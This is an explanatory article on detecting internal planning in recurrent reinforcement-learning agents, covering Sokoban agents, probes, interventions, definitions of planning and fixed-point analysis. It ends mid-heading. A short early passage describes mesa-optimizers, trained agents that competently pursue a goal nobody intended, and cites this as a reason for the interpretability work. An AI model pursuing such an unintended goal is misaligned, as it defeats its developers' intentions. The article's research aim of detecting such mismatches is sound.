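# Detecting internal planning in recurrent agents by dynamical-systems analysis

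## Recurrent agents and why their planning is hard to see

A recurrent agent is a computer program that acts in an environment one step at a time and carries forward a memory of earlier steps. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program acts well. Researchers build recurrent agents for games, navigation and robot control, mostly for tasks where a single observation doesn't give the agent all the information it needs.

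Some recurrent agents act as though they think ahead. They solve puzzles in which one early mistake makes a solution impossible, and they solve more of them when given extra time before the first move. This behavior does not prove that they plan. One way to investigate is to treat the network's memory as a point that moves with every step and study its path using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a state changes over time under a fixed rule.

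### A policy with a memory

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A recurrent policy is a network that chooses from the current observation together with a hidden state, the vector of activations (the numbers its units put out) that the network passes to its own next step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write this as two equations. The first updates the memory:

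$$h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h_t, o_t)$$

Here the function $f$ takes the hidden state $h_t$ and the observation $o_t$ at step $t$ and returns the next hidden state. The second equation chooses the action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, o_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ gives each possible action a probability, and the agent samples its action $a_t$ from these probabilities. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed after training, so anything the agent learns about the maze it is in must be stored in $h$.

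To see the equations at work, imagine a very small agent in a corridor four squares long. The last square is a junction, with food either one square above it or one square below. A lamp on the first square shines green if the food is above and red if it is below, and the agent sees only the square it stands on. It can't see the lamp from the junction, so a policy that uses only the current observation has to guess. A recurrent policy can reach the food every time by storing one number, $h$, which starts at 0. The update adds 1 at a green lamp, subtracts 1 at a red one, and otherwise leaves $h$ unchanged. The agent walks right until the junction, then turns up if $h$ is positive and down if it is negative. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that when an observation does not give the complete state of the environment, a good policy has to depend on the history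 of observations and actions.

A trained network's memory is harder to interpret than a single number whose update rule you wrote yourself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose memory cells hold 6,144 numbers, 32 for each of 64 squares in each of three layers, and training doesn't label any of them. The environment adds to the difficulty because each action changes what the agent observes next, and each observation changes the hidden state $h$. A pattern in $h$ may therefore reflect the maze as much as the network. For this reason, Li and colleagues analyse the agent and environment together, as one system whose state includes both.

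### Learning without a model

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts its behavior. One of the two families of reinforcement learning methods is model-based. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model-based method as one that first estimates from data the state and reward that follow each action, then runs a planning algorithm on that estimate. For example, the game-playing program MuZero learns a model of its environment and searches through possible continuations before each move.

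Model-free reinforcement learning gives the agent no explicit model of its environment and no built-in planning procedure. In the common actor-critic form, the network outputs a forecast of future reward alongside its action probabilities. When an action turns out better than the forecast, training adjusts the weights to make that action more likely in similar circumstances, and when it turns out worse, training makes it less likely. This procedure does not require the agent to predict where an action will lead.

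A network trained with a "model-free" method may still learn to plan, because the term describes the training and not what the finished network computes. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues reasoned that a recurrent network with enough capacity can represent many algorithms, including approximate planning, and can spread the computation over several passes. If the environment produces far more layouts than a network could memorise, working out the effects of moves should earn more reward than relying on a stock of fixed responses, so training should favour it. They tested this with the DRC, a recurrent network that runs its layers several times before each action, and found that it behaved in many respects like a planner.

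They acknowledged that they were judging the agent's behaviour and had not looked for a mechanism. They tested whether it generalised to new layouts, learned from little data and benefited from extra time. Each of these results could have an explanation other than planning. In the post *Pacing outside the box*, researchers at FAR AI, a safety research organisation, described a replication of the agent and took its gains from extra time as highly suggestive of planning. A reader asked whether the extra passes might only be extracting more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network without memory would. Bush and colleagues give a broader alternative, that the agent may have learned complex heuristics, rules of thumb that happen to produce play that looks like planning. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

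### Why the difference matters

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that two models that behave identically on every test may carry out very different computations. The difference appears when circumstances change. Suppose two agents train in buildings where the left-hand door always leads to the exit and a green tile always marks the exit. One agent learns to take the left-hand door, while the other learns to work out a route to the green tile. No test in these buildings will distinguish them, but if the left-hand door is bricked up, the first agent will walk into the wall and the second will take another route.

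So far the agent that plans has the advantage, but its planning can also serve the wrong goal. If someone moves the green tile to a storeroom, this agent will find its way there, past whatever obstacles lie between, because it learned to seek the tile and not the exit. An agent following a rule that no longer fits tends to fail clumsily, whereas one that plans toward the wrong goal can competently do something nobody wanted. This is the worry behind the term mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues an objective by internal optimization. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives this worry as a reason for the work, since such a system may take on goals that differ from the training objective, and knowing how networks plan and represent objectives could help to detect or correct the mismatch.

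### Sokoban

Much of the evidence on planning in recurrent agents comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent has to push boxes onto target squares. Bush and colleagues use an eight-by-eight board with four boxes, four targets and some walls. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. If it moves onto a square with a box, the box slides one square in the same direction, unless a wall or a second box is in the way, in which case neither agent nor box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. It loses 0.01 points at every step, gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and gains 10 more for filling all four targets. An episode ends when the puzzle is solved or after roughly 120 steps. Taufeeque and colleagues use nearly the same rules but deduct 0.1 points per step.

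The ban on pulling is what makes the game hard. Here is a miniature level with one box (B), one target (T), the agent (A) and walls (#):

```
######
#    #
# B T#
# A  #
######
```

The agent can solve the level in four moves. It goes left and up to reach the left side of the box, then pushes right twice. If it goes up first instead, it pushes the box into the top row, against the wall. It can't push the box back down, because it would have to stand above the box, inside the wall. The box can still slide sideways, but the target is not in that row, so the level is lost after one move. Three more moves (right, up, left) would put the box in the top left corner, where the agent can't push it in any direction.

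Going up loses 0.01 points, the same as going left, so the immediate reward doesn't reveal the mistake. Only later does the agent miss out on 11 points. An agent can avoid the mistake by foreseeing where the push leads or by following a learned rule such as "never push a box against a wall that has no target beside it". An onlooker would see the same four moves either way. Simple rules like this one fail sooner with four boxes, because a box that reaches its target too early may block the way for another. On boards of unlimited size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. The trained agents do make such errors. *Pacing outside the box* describes levels in which the network starts on a greedy solution and can then no longer reach the real one.

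### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a chosen feature from a network's activations without changing the network. For each possible answer $k$, the probe has a weight vector $w_k$ and computes a score $w_k^\top g$ from the activations $g$. It predicts the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues used probes to test whether their agent's memory contains the future routes of the boxes. They let the agent play thousands of episodes, then labelled every square at every step with the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off it, or with "never". They trained the probe to predict this label from the 32 activations that one layer holds for that square. The probe had only 160 weights, too few to compute much on its own. The same kind of probe trained on the raw image of the board did far worse, so the hidden state represents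 the routes more directly than the board does.

A probe can find information that a network does not use. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a simple network in which the information a probe finds plays no part in the output, by design. Recurrent networks are especially prone to this because they retain traces of past inputs even when nothing needs them. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, left the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting weights and trained only the layers around it. The untrained memory still supported recall over hundreds of steps. A probe could read an old observation from such a memory even though it was never trained to keep that observation.

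An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to test whether a network uses a representation by seeing how its behaviour changes. Geiger and colleagues explain the logic with a network that adds three numbers, so that it answers 6 when given 1, 2 and 3. To test the hypothesis that a certain group of units holds the sum of the first two numbers, one runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies that group's activations, and pastes them into the run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the answer must become 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues add a probe's own vector $w_k$ to the activations at a square and watch whether the agent changes its route to match. They also add random vectors of similar size for comparison, since almost any large disturbance will change behaviour somehow.

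Probing and intervention can give very different results. Taufeeque and colleagues probed their Sokoban network for the box it would move next, and the probe scored 74 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Altering the activations along that probe's direction changed the agent's action as intended in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Their probe for the direction of each box scored 86, and interventions using it worked in 49 per cent of cases. The best layer for probing may also differ from the best layer for intervening. In a nine-layer agent that Bush and colleagues examined, probes for the box routes did somewhat better at layer 8, while interventions did much better at layer 6. A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one because, as Barez and colleagues note, a network may store the same information twice and use the second copy when the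 first is altered.

Finding an intervention that works is also harder than finding a probe that works. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but not the published answers. The teams rediscovered 75.8 per cent of the findings on average, and recovered more of the findings that probes can show than of those that interventions can show.

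The agent in the corridor passes both tests without comparing any routes. Halfway to the junction, a probe on its single number predicts the coming turn without error, and changing that number from 1 to −1 makes the agent turn down instead of up. Its memory thus contains a future move, and that move governs what it does. But the agent only saw a lamp and stored the result. To distinguish it from a network that works out its route, we have to follow the hidden state over time and see how it reached its current value, whether it passed through other routes and abandoned them, where it came to rest, and what sets it moving again when the board changes.

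## What counts as a plan, as planning and as search

The corridor agent stores its next turn in memory, and changing that memory changes the turn. Whether this counts as planning depends on the definition, and researchers use different ones. Some require only that a network contain information about its own future actions. Others require that it predict the results of those actions, or that it compare several courses of action and pick one.

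### Holding a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan simply as a sequence of future actions. Every agent has a plan in this sense, because it will do something at each future step. Their definition of a causally represented plan is more useful. Let $z_t$ be the network's internal state now and $s_k$ a situation the agent might be in at a later step $k$. A simple readout $m$, such as a linear probe, has to predict what the agent will do there:

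$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k) \quad \text{for } k > t$$

The prediction only has to be accurate on average. In addition, when an experimenter changes $z_t$, the agent's later actions have to change to match what $m$ reads from the altered state.

The readout must be simple, like the small probes used in Sokoban, because a powerful one could compute a route itself. Similarly, the decoder in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) predicts ten actions at once so that it can't use its earlier predictions to work out later ones.

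A plan does not have to include every move. In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016) asked people to plan journeys on an imaginary subway. The results suggest that people organised a journey by lines and changes of line, which takes less effort than representing each station. A probe trained only to predict the next station might miss such a plan.

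Researchers who study language models also distinguish between reading a plan and changing it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses "planning-compatible" for information that a probe can detect, and "planning site" for a place where altering activations changes later output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning more strictly. The representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although such counting takes no planning. When the language model Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", internal features for "accountant" become active and lead it to write "an" instead of "a". A model might also represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas",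 but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" has no influence on the words before it.

### Planning and search

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. An agent can have a causally represented plan without evaluating it in this way. They also limit the term to planning at decision time. This excludes background planning, in which an agent uses a model of its environment during training to improve its policy.

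The usual definition in reinforcement learning is stricter and requires an explicit world model, a component that predicts the results of actions for use in a planning procedure. AlphaZero, for instance, starts with the rules of its game and uses them in a search procedure that programmers wrote. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement because a model-free agent has no explicit model by definition, so the stricter definition would rule out planning before anyone looked inside the network. They require only that the agent predict consequences in some form. This makes the claim harder to prove because there is no labelled component to examine, so they rely on indirect signs of evaluation, such as the agent abandoning or improving a bad plan.

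They liken their characterisation to one from neuroscience. *Planning in the brain* (Mattar and Lengyel, 2022) defines planning as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Taken literally, this does not specify how the agent knows the outcomes, so remembering them might be enough. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning more narrowly, as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value.

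This is close to what Taufeeque and colleagues call search, which means generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. The evaluation may be rough, but there must be competing plans. An agent could therefore plan without searching by forming a single route, detecting that it fails and repairing it. The choice of words affects the conclusions. Bush and colleagues describe their Sokoban agent as planning by a kind of search. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network of the same design and report that it has a causally represented plan, but they conclude, with low confidence, that it does not search.

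### Four devices that make the same moves

Take the one-box Sokoban level whose solution is left, up, right, right. At least four devices could produce these moves.

The simplest agent keeps a list of the four moves in memory, along with a counter. At each step it makes the next move on the list without looking at the board.

Another device uses a table of cached action values. For every board it met in training, the table holds one number per move, an estimate of the total reward if the device makes that move and then plays well. With the rewards that Bush and colleagues use, going left from the start is worth 11 − 4 × 0.01 = 10.96. Going down bumps into the wall and wastes a step, so it is worth 10.95. Going right wastes two steps and is worth 10.94. Going up makes the level unsolvable, and the device then loses 0.01 points per step until time runs out, so it is worth about −1.2. The device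 makes the move with the largest value and then looks up the next board.

A one-step greedy rule predicts the board after each possible move and gives each resulting board a penalty. The penalty is the agent's distance from the square to the left of the box, plus the box's distance from the target, both counted along rows and columns. Going left gives 1 + 2 = 3, going down 2 + 2 = 4, going up 2 + 3 = 5, and going right 3 + 2 = 5. The rule therefore selects left, and the next three moves reduce the penalty to 0.

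The last device generates and compares routes before it moves. It predicts that "left, up, right, right" will put the box on the target, and that "up, left, up, right, right" will leave the box in the corner one square above the target. It then follows the better route.

| Device | Causally represented plan | Evaluates predicted consequences | Searches among plans | Explicit world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
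| Recited list | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cached action values | No | No | No | No |
| One-step greedy rule | Next move only | One move ahead | Among single moves only | Yes |
| Route comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the device that recites a list holds a plan, because anyone can read the moves from its memory, and overwriting one changes what it does. Whoever wrote the list may have planned, but the device evaluates nothing, so it does not meet the conditions of Bush and colleagues. It also fails Hanna and Ameisen's test, because the last move on the list has no influence on the earlier ones.

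The lookup table is a less clear case than its row suggests. Its numbers reflect consequences seen in past games, and the agent predicts nothing when it chooses a move. Still, you could look up a board the agent has not reached yet and read off what it would do there, much as the readout $m$ does with $s_k$. The table fails the definition only because training fixed it in advance, so it isn't part of the changing state $z_t$. A Sokoban network that stores a direction for each square also holds a kind of table, but it has to fill it in anew for every level.

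The greedy rule technically counts as a search, because it scores four one-move plans and selects the best, and neither team sets a minimum plan length. Other methods fall between the greedy rule and a comparison of full routes. For example, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a scheme called plan-until-habit, which simulates a few moves ahead and then uses cached values to judge the positions it reaches. Reporting how far ahead an agent predicts is therefore more informative than reporting only whether it plans.

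Adding one wall to the level separates the devices:

```
######
#    #
# B T#
##A  #
######
```

The reciting device hits the new wall, then goes up and makes the level unsolvable. The table has no entry for this board. Under the greedy rule, choosing left or down keeps the penalty at 4 and any other move raises it to 5, so the agent stays where it is forever. The route comparer goes around the box (right, up, up, left, left, down) and then pushes it right twice.

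An agent could also solve the new level without comparing routes, by using a table trained on this board or a greedy rule with a better penalty. If the penalty were exactly the number of moves left on the best route, the greedy rule would never make a mistake. The planning would then happen when the penalty is calculated.

### Cases that divide the definitions

Suppose a network forms one route at a time and replaces it when it fails. Bush and colleagues would call this planning if the network drops the route because of where it leads. Whether it is also search depends on whether search requires competing plans to exist at the same time. That requirement would probably exclude much of what brains do. Mattar and Lengyel reviewed recordings from several species and concluded that they fit serial planning, in which possibilities come one after another, although the data could not settle the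 finer details. It seems more reasonable to count alternatives that come in turn as search, as long as the predicted outcome of one route causes the switch to another. A network that drifts between routes for unrelated reasons has an unstable plan and is not searching.

Evaluation can also be spread over many small updates. For example, suppose every free square in a maze holds a number. The exit holds 0 and all other squares start with a very large number. In each round, every square except the exit changes its number to one more than the smallest number next to it. Eventually each number equals the distance to the exit, and an agent that always steps to the lowest neighbouring number takes a shortest route. The numbers predict how many moves remain and guide the agent, so the procedure arguably meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions, even though it never writes out two routes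 and compares them. It is doubtful that the procedure counts as search, because it only compares neighbouring squares.

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* treats a related process as planning. It proposes that a recurrent network can infer a sequence of actions from goals and constraints by settling into a stable state, and so evaluate many possible futures in parallel. The paper contrasts this with sequential search, which adapts easily to new environments but is slow when a decision is due. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe local updates in a Sokoban network that extend pieces of a path, cut them back at obstacles and let stronger pieces suppress weaker ones, which they call a planning-like algorithm.

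The test for such systems is whether information about distant consequences affects the choice of the first move. In the maze of numbers, closing a door near the exit can change the agent's first step, but only after the change has spread back to the agent, one square per round. If such changes never affect a network's first move, its local updates are not evaluating routes.

Planning can also become compressed into a quick response. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, give the example of commuting to work, where a problem with many possible solutions may shrink with experience to checking whether it is rush hour and taking the route known to work best. The commuter then does not plan at the moment of choice, though they may have planned earlier. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people simulate outcomes when they receive a reward and even while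 resting, and they describe models in which the habit system learns from the results of planning. A network with fixed weights may retain such responses from training. Using them does not count as planning under a definition limited to decision time.

Psychologists test for compressed responses with outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenters then pair one flavour with illness in a different setting, and offer the levers again without giving any pellets. An animal that predicts what each lever brings will favour the lever for the flavour that is still good, whereas one that relies on cached values will not distinguish between the levers. According to Akam and colleagues, behaviour is sensitive to devaluation at first but can become insensitive with extensive training.

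### How strict the definition should be

The main argument for a loose definition is that training does not organise a network into the parts a programmer would have chosen. If only an explicit model and a handwritten search procedure counted, researchers would overlook networks that do the same job in another way. A loose definition is also useful for monitoring. If a plan can be read and altered, someone monitoring the agent can see where it is heading and stop it, whether the agent worked out the route or is reciting a memorised list.

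The argument for a strict definition is that people who hear that an agent plans will expect it to find another way when its usual route is blocked, and an agent following a memorized list of actions can't do that. A loose definition is also easy to meet, because almost any network that behaves regularly contains some information about what it will do next. Hanna and Ameisen insist on causal evidence for this reason.

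These arguments support different claims, which are easier to distinguish with separate words. "Plan" can refer to the representation, "planning" to cases in which predicted consequences determine what the agent does, and "search" to cases in which several candidates compete. None of them requires a separate world model, although an agent needs some information about what its actions do to predict their consequences. The strict definitions rightly require evidence of prediction, but they go too far if they also require prediction to take a particular form.

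### Why behaviour does not settle the question

Psychologists have tried to detect planning from choices alone, most often with the two-step task. On each trial, a person chooses between actions A and B. In the original version, A leads to state *a* 70 per cent of the time and to state *b* otherwise, while B does the reverse. The person then chooses again and wins a reward with a probability that drifts between 0.25 and 0.75.

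Suppose someone chooses B, lands in *a* by a rare transition, and wins. A simple model-free learner will tend to repeat B, because B was followed by a reward. A person who uses knowledge of the transitions will tend to switch to A, which usually leads to *a*. Researchers therefore took switching after a rare transition led to a win, and staying after one led to a loss, as a sign of model-based planning.

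Akam and colleagues simulated agents that show the same pattern without predicting where any action leads. In their simplified task, the usual transition occurs 80 per cent of the time, and each of the two states, *a* and *b*, offers only one action. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the two swap every 50 trials. Their "reward-as-cue" agent learns a fixed response to each possible result of the last trial. It chooses action A after a win in *a* or a loss in *b*, and action B after a win in *b* or a loss in *a*. This habit produces the supposed sign of planning, but researchers can still detect it because only the most recent trial affects the agent's choice.

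Their "latent-state" agent is harder to detect. It carries forward the probability that *a* is currently the better state. If this starts at 0.5, a win in *a* raises it to 0.8, because such a win is four times as likely when *a* is the better state. Allowing for a 2 per cent chance that the states have since swapped lowers it to 0.788, and a second win in *a* raises it to about 0.94. The agent usually chooses A when the probability is above one half and B when it is below. The influence of earlier trials fades gradually, as it does for the model-based agent, and the two agents earned about the same in the simulations. Yet the latent-state agent is little more than the corridor agent with a better memory, because it maps a stored number to an action and never simulates what the action will do.

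Even the simple model-free learner looked like a planner on the simplified task. When it already strongly prefers the better action, it is likely both to repeat that action and to experience wins after common transitions and losses after rare ones. In the analysis, these outcomes are then correlated with repeating the action, although the learner ignores the transitions. Akam and colleagues confirmed that adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removes this error.

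They do not conclude that the studies of people are wrong. Most participants complete only about 200 trials and hear in advance how the task works, so they have little opportunity or need to develop such habits. Fitting models to the choices from simulated sessions of 10,000 trials could also distinguish the latent-state agent from the model-based one, though the differences were small. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite work arguing that the opposite confusion is also possible, since choices that look model-free may come from planning with mistaken beliefs about the task.

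A trained network is more like an overtrained animal than a human volunteer. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied had 250 million steps of practice, ample opportunity to pick up habits that look like planning. This is a reason to be cautious about results like those in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), where model-free recurrent agents explored and revisited places in ways usually associated with model-based agents. In language models, two different processes can produce the same kind of performance. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on a poem task where earlier work had shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned.

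Better tasks can help distinguish planning from other strategies. Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing which action leads to which state, so that the place of the last reward no longer indicates the best next choice. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* never showed participants the same map twice, which makes cached strategies unlikely because they take long practice to learn. Using new levels is a weaker precaution for a Sokoban agent that has trained on 900,000 of them. The agent can't solve a new level from memorised boards, but a rule of thumb that worked on most of the old levels may well work on the new one. Akam and colleagues also suggest using neural data to identify the strategy, because choices may not be enough. With an artificial network, researchers can record every activation.

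## How fixed points and attractors are found in a trained network

With thousands of activations changing at every step, dynamical-systems analysis starts with the hidden states at which the change stops. A hidden state $h^*$ is a fixed point under the input $x$ if the update leaves it unchanged:

$$F(h^*, x) = h^*$$

Here $F$ is the network's update function. Close to a fixed point, $F$ acts almost like multiplication by a matrix, which is much easier to analyse than the whole network. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed that a trained network's fixed points, and its simplified behaviour around them, could reveal how it performs its task, and they gave a procedure for finding these points.

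### A network with one unit

The idea is easiest to see in a network with a single unit, whose update is

$$h' = \tanh(2h + x)$$

Here $h'$ is the next hidden state, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With no input ($x = 0$) there are three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.957.

The slope of the update at a fixed point determines whether nearby states return to it. At a fixed point $h^*$ of this network, the slope is $2(1 - h^{*2})$. At 0 the slope is 2, so the point is unstable, and a state 0.01 away will be about 0.02 away after one step and 0.04 away after two. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so each step removes roughly five sixths of a small deviation. These two points are therefore attractors, states to which nearby states return. Every positive starting state ends up at 0.957, so the positive numbers are its basin of attraction,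 and the negative numbers are the basin of −0.957. The unit can therefore store one bit, the sign of its starting state.

A constant input moves the fixed points. The table gives their positions, with the slopes in brackets.

| Input $x$ | Negative attractor | Unstable point | Positive attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.957 (0.17) | 0 (2.00) | 0.957 (0.17) |
| 0.3 | −0.908 (0.35) | −0.311 (1.81) | 0.978 (0.09) |
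| 0.5 | −0.802 (0.71) | −0.585 (1.32) | 0.986 (0.06) |
| 0.6 | none | none | 0.989 (0.05) |

As $x$ rises, the negative attractor and the unstable point approach each other. They meet at $h = -0.707$ and $x \approx 0.533$, where the slope is 1, and above that input neither exists. The number of attractors therefore depends on the input, so saying that this network has two is incomplete.

An input can change the network's memory by making an attractor disappear. Suppose the state is at −0.957 and the network receives an input of 0.6. After 11 steps the state has reached −0.15, and if the input stops then, it falls back to −0.957. After 12 steps it has reached 0.30, and it will continue to 0.957 without further input. The state spends most of these steps around −0.74, where each update moves it by only about 0.03. Sussillo and Barak call a slow region left by a vanished fixed point a ghost.

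### Saddles, lines and cycles

Networks with more units can have more kinds of fixed point. Two copies of the unit running side by side without input have nine fixed points, one for each pairing of −0.957, 0 and 0.957. The four pairs that contain no zero are stable, and (0, 0) repels in every direction. The other four, such as (0, 0.957), are saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. If the first unit starts at 0.01 and the second at 0.9, the second soon settles near 0.957 while the first is still close to 0. The pair is then near the saddle, but it moves away toward (0.957, 0.957). If the first unit starts at −0.01 instead, the pair goes to (−0.957, 0.957). States that converge exactly to a saddle form the boundary between two basins, so saddles help explain why a network reaches one outcome and not another.

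A line attractor is a continuous line of fixed points. States off the line return to it, and a state pushed along the line stays in its new position. The update that keeps $h_1$ and halves $h_2$ has a line attractor, because $h_2$ shrinks to 0 while $h_1$ stays the same. A network can use a line attractor to store a quantity, such as a running total. Training rarely produces a perfect one. If $h_1$ shrinks by 0.1% at each step, only the point at 0 is fixed, and nearby points on the line are slow points, which are states that the update changes very little.

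A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the system repeats and returns to after a small disturbance. Reversing the sign of the weight in the one-unit network gives $h' = \tanh(-2h)$, which settles into alternating between 0.957 and −0.957. Its only fixed point, 0, is unstable, so finding it does not reveal where the network ends up. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) treat a state in a cycle of $m$ steps as a fixed point of $m$ successive updates. Here both states satisfy $F(F(h)) = h$, and each two-step cycle multiplies a small disturbance by about 0.17 × 0.17, or 0.03.

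### The search

One can find a stable fixed point by running the network with a constant input until it stops moving. Running the update backwards, where that is possible, finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles. Sussillo and Barak therefore minimise a measure of speed, which for a network that moves in steps is

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

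This is half the squared distance the state moves in one update. It is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. Their networks ran in continuous time, so they used velocity in place of $F(h,x) - h$, but they note that the method also applies easily to step-by-step networks.

The researcher first chooses an input to hold constant. The trained network then performs its usual task while the researcher records the hidden states it visits, and a random sample of these states provides the starting points. From each one, an optimiser changes $h$ to lower $q$, while the weights stay as they are. The gradient it follows is

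$$\nabla q = (J - I)^\top \big(F(h, x) - h\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much a small change in each unit alters every unit at the next step.

Lowering $q$ can find points that the network moves away from when it runs. In the one-unit network with $x = 0$, the state 0.3 moves to 0.54, then 0.79, and on toward 0.957. Gradient descent on $q$ from 0.3 goes to 0 instead, as it does from any start within 0.44 of 0.

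The optimiser can also stop at a point where $q$ is not zero. By the formula, this can happen only where $J - I$ is singular, meaning that $J$ has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The ghost in the one-unit network is an example, since at an input of 0.6 its slope is 1 and $q$ is about 0.0006. Sussillo and Barak keep such points, and can also stop the search at any state where $q$ falls below a chosen cutoff. They argue that few realistic tasks need endless memory, so training may well produce a slow point where a designer would have put a fixed point. Noise can also make slow and fixed points indistinguishable.

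Finally, the researcher discards candidates whose $q$ is too large and merges those that nearly coincide. Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states of a 1,000-unit memory network and obtained 26 distinct fixed points. On a line attractor the number of points means little, because searches from different starting states may stop at different places along the line. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected about 500 points for each architecture they trained, and the arrangement of the points mattered rather than their number.

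### From the Jacobian to stability and memory

For a network with many units, the Jacobian $J$ replaces the slope. If $\delta$ is a small deviation from a fixed point, it becomes approximately $J\delta$ after one step and $J^k\delta$ after $k$ steps. An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction that $J$ only stretches or shrinks, by a factor $\lambda$ called the eigenvalue. A deviation along that direction fades if $|\lambda|$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The point is stable if every eigenvalue is below 1 in size, and a saddle if some are below and others above. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation. For example, a pair with size 0.9 and angle 45° makes the state spiral inward and complete a turn every eight steps.

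Each fading direction has a time constant, the number of steps in which a deviation shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size:

$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

At the fixed points ±0.957 in the one-unit network, this is about 0.6 steps. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives 100 steps and one of 0.999 gives 1,000, so a small error in an eigenvalue near 1 greatly changes the estimated memory. For growing directions the formula gives a negative number, whose size is the number of steps a deviation takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

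The second matrix is the input Jacobian, which describes how a small change in the input affects the next hidden state. Multiplying an input by this matrix and then repeatedly by $J$ gives an estimate of its remaining effect on the hidden state at each later step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used this method to estimate how a single word affects a network's final classification of a review.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem supports replacing a network with its linear approximation. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, summarise it as guaranteeing that the two behave in qualitatively the same way near a hyperbolic fixed point. In a network that moves in steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the linear approximation has absolute value 1. The usual version of the theorem for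 such networks also assumes that the update is smooth and invertible near the point. Under these conditions, a saddle of the linear approximation is also a saddle of the network, and the number of directions leading in is the same for both, as is the number leading out.

The theorem does not apply when an eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1. The updates $h' = \tanh(h)$ and $h' = h + h^3/3$ both have slope 1 at 0, so they share a linear approximation in which a nearby state does not move. In the full updates, the first draws nearby states toward 0, so slowly that going from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 450 steps, while the second pushes them away. This exception matters because a perfect line attractor has an eigenvalue of 1 at every point. Smith and colleagues remark that it has not seemed to cause major problems in practice, but the safest check is still to run the full network from the point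 being studied. Sussillo and Barak did this with their slow points, following the network for 1,000 seconds of simulated time when a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds.

The theorem also does not specify how far from the point the approximation remains accurate. In the one-unit network, a state 0.1 below the upper attractor is 0.020 below it after one step, and the linear estimate of that distance is 0.017. For a state 0.9 below the attractor, at 0.057, the linear estimate of the next state is 0.81, but the true value is 0.11.

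The linear approximation around a slow point has to include a small constant drift. It is useful when the state is far enough from the slow point that the linear part outweighs the drift, but close enough that the curvature of the update doesn't matter. Researchers sometimes need to linearize the network further from its fixed points. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that words such as "not" push the hidden state off the line attractor for a few steps and change the effect of the words that follow. To capture this, they computed the input Jacobian at the displaced state.

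### Choices that affect the result

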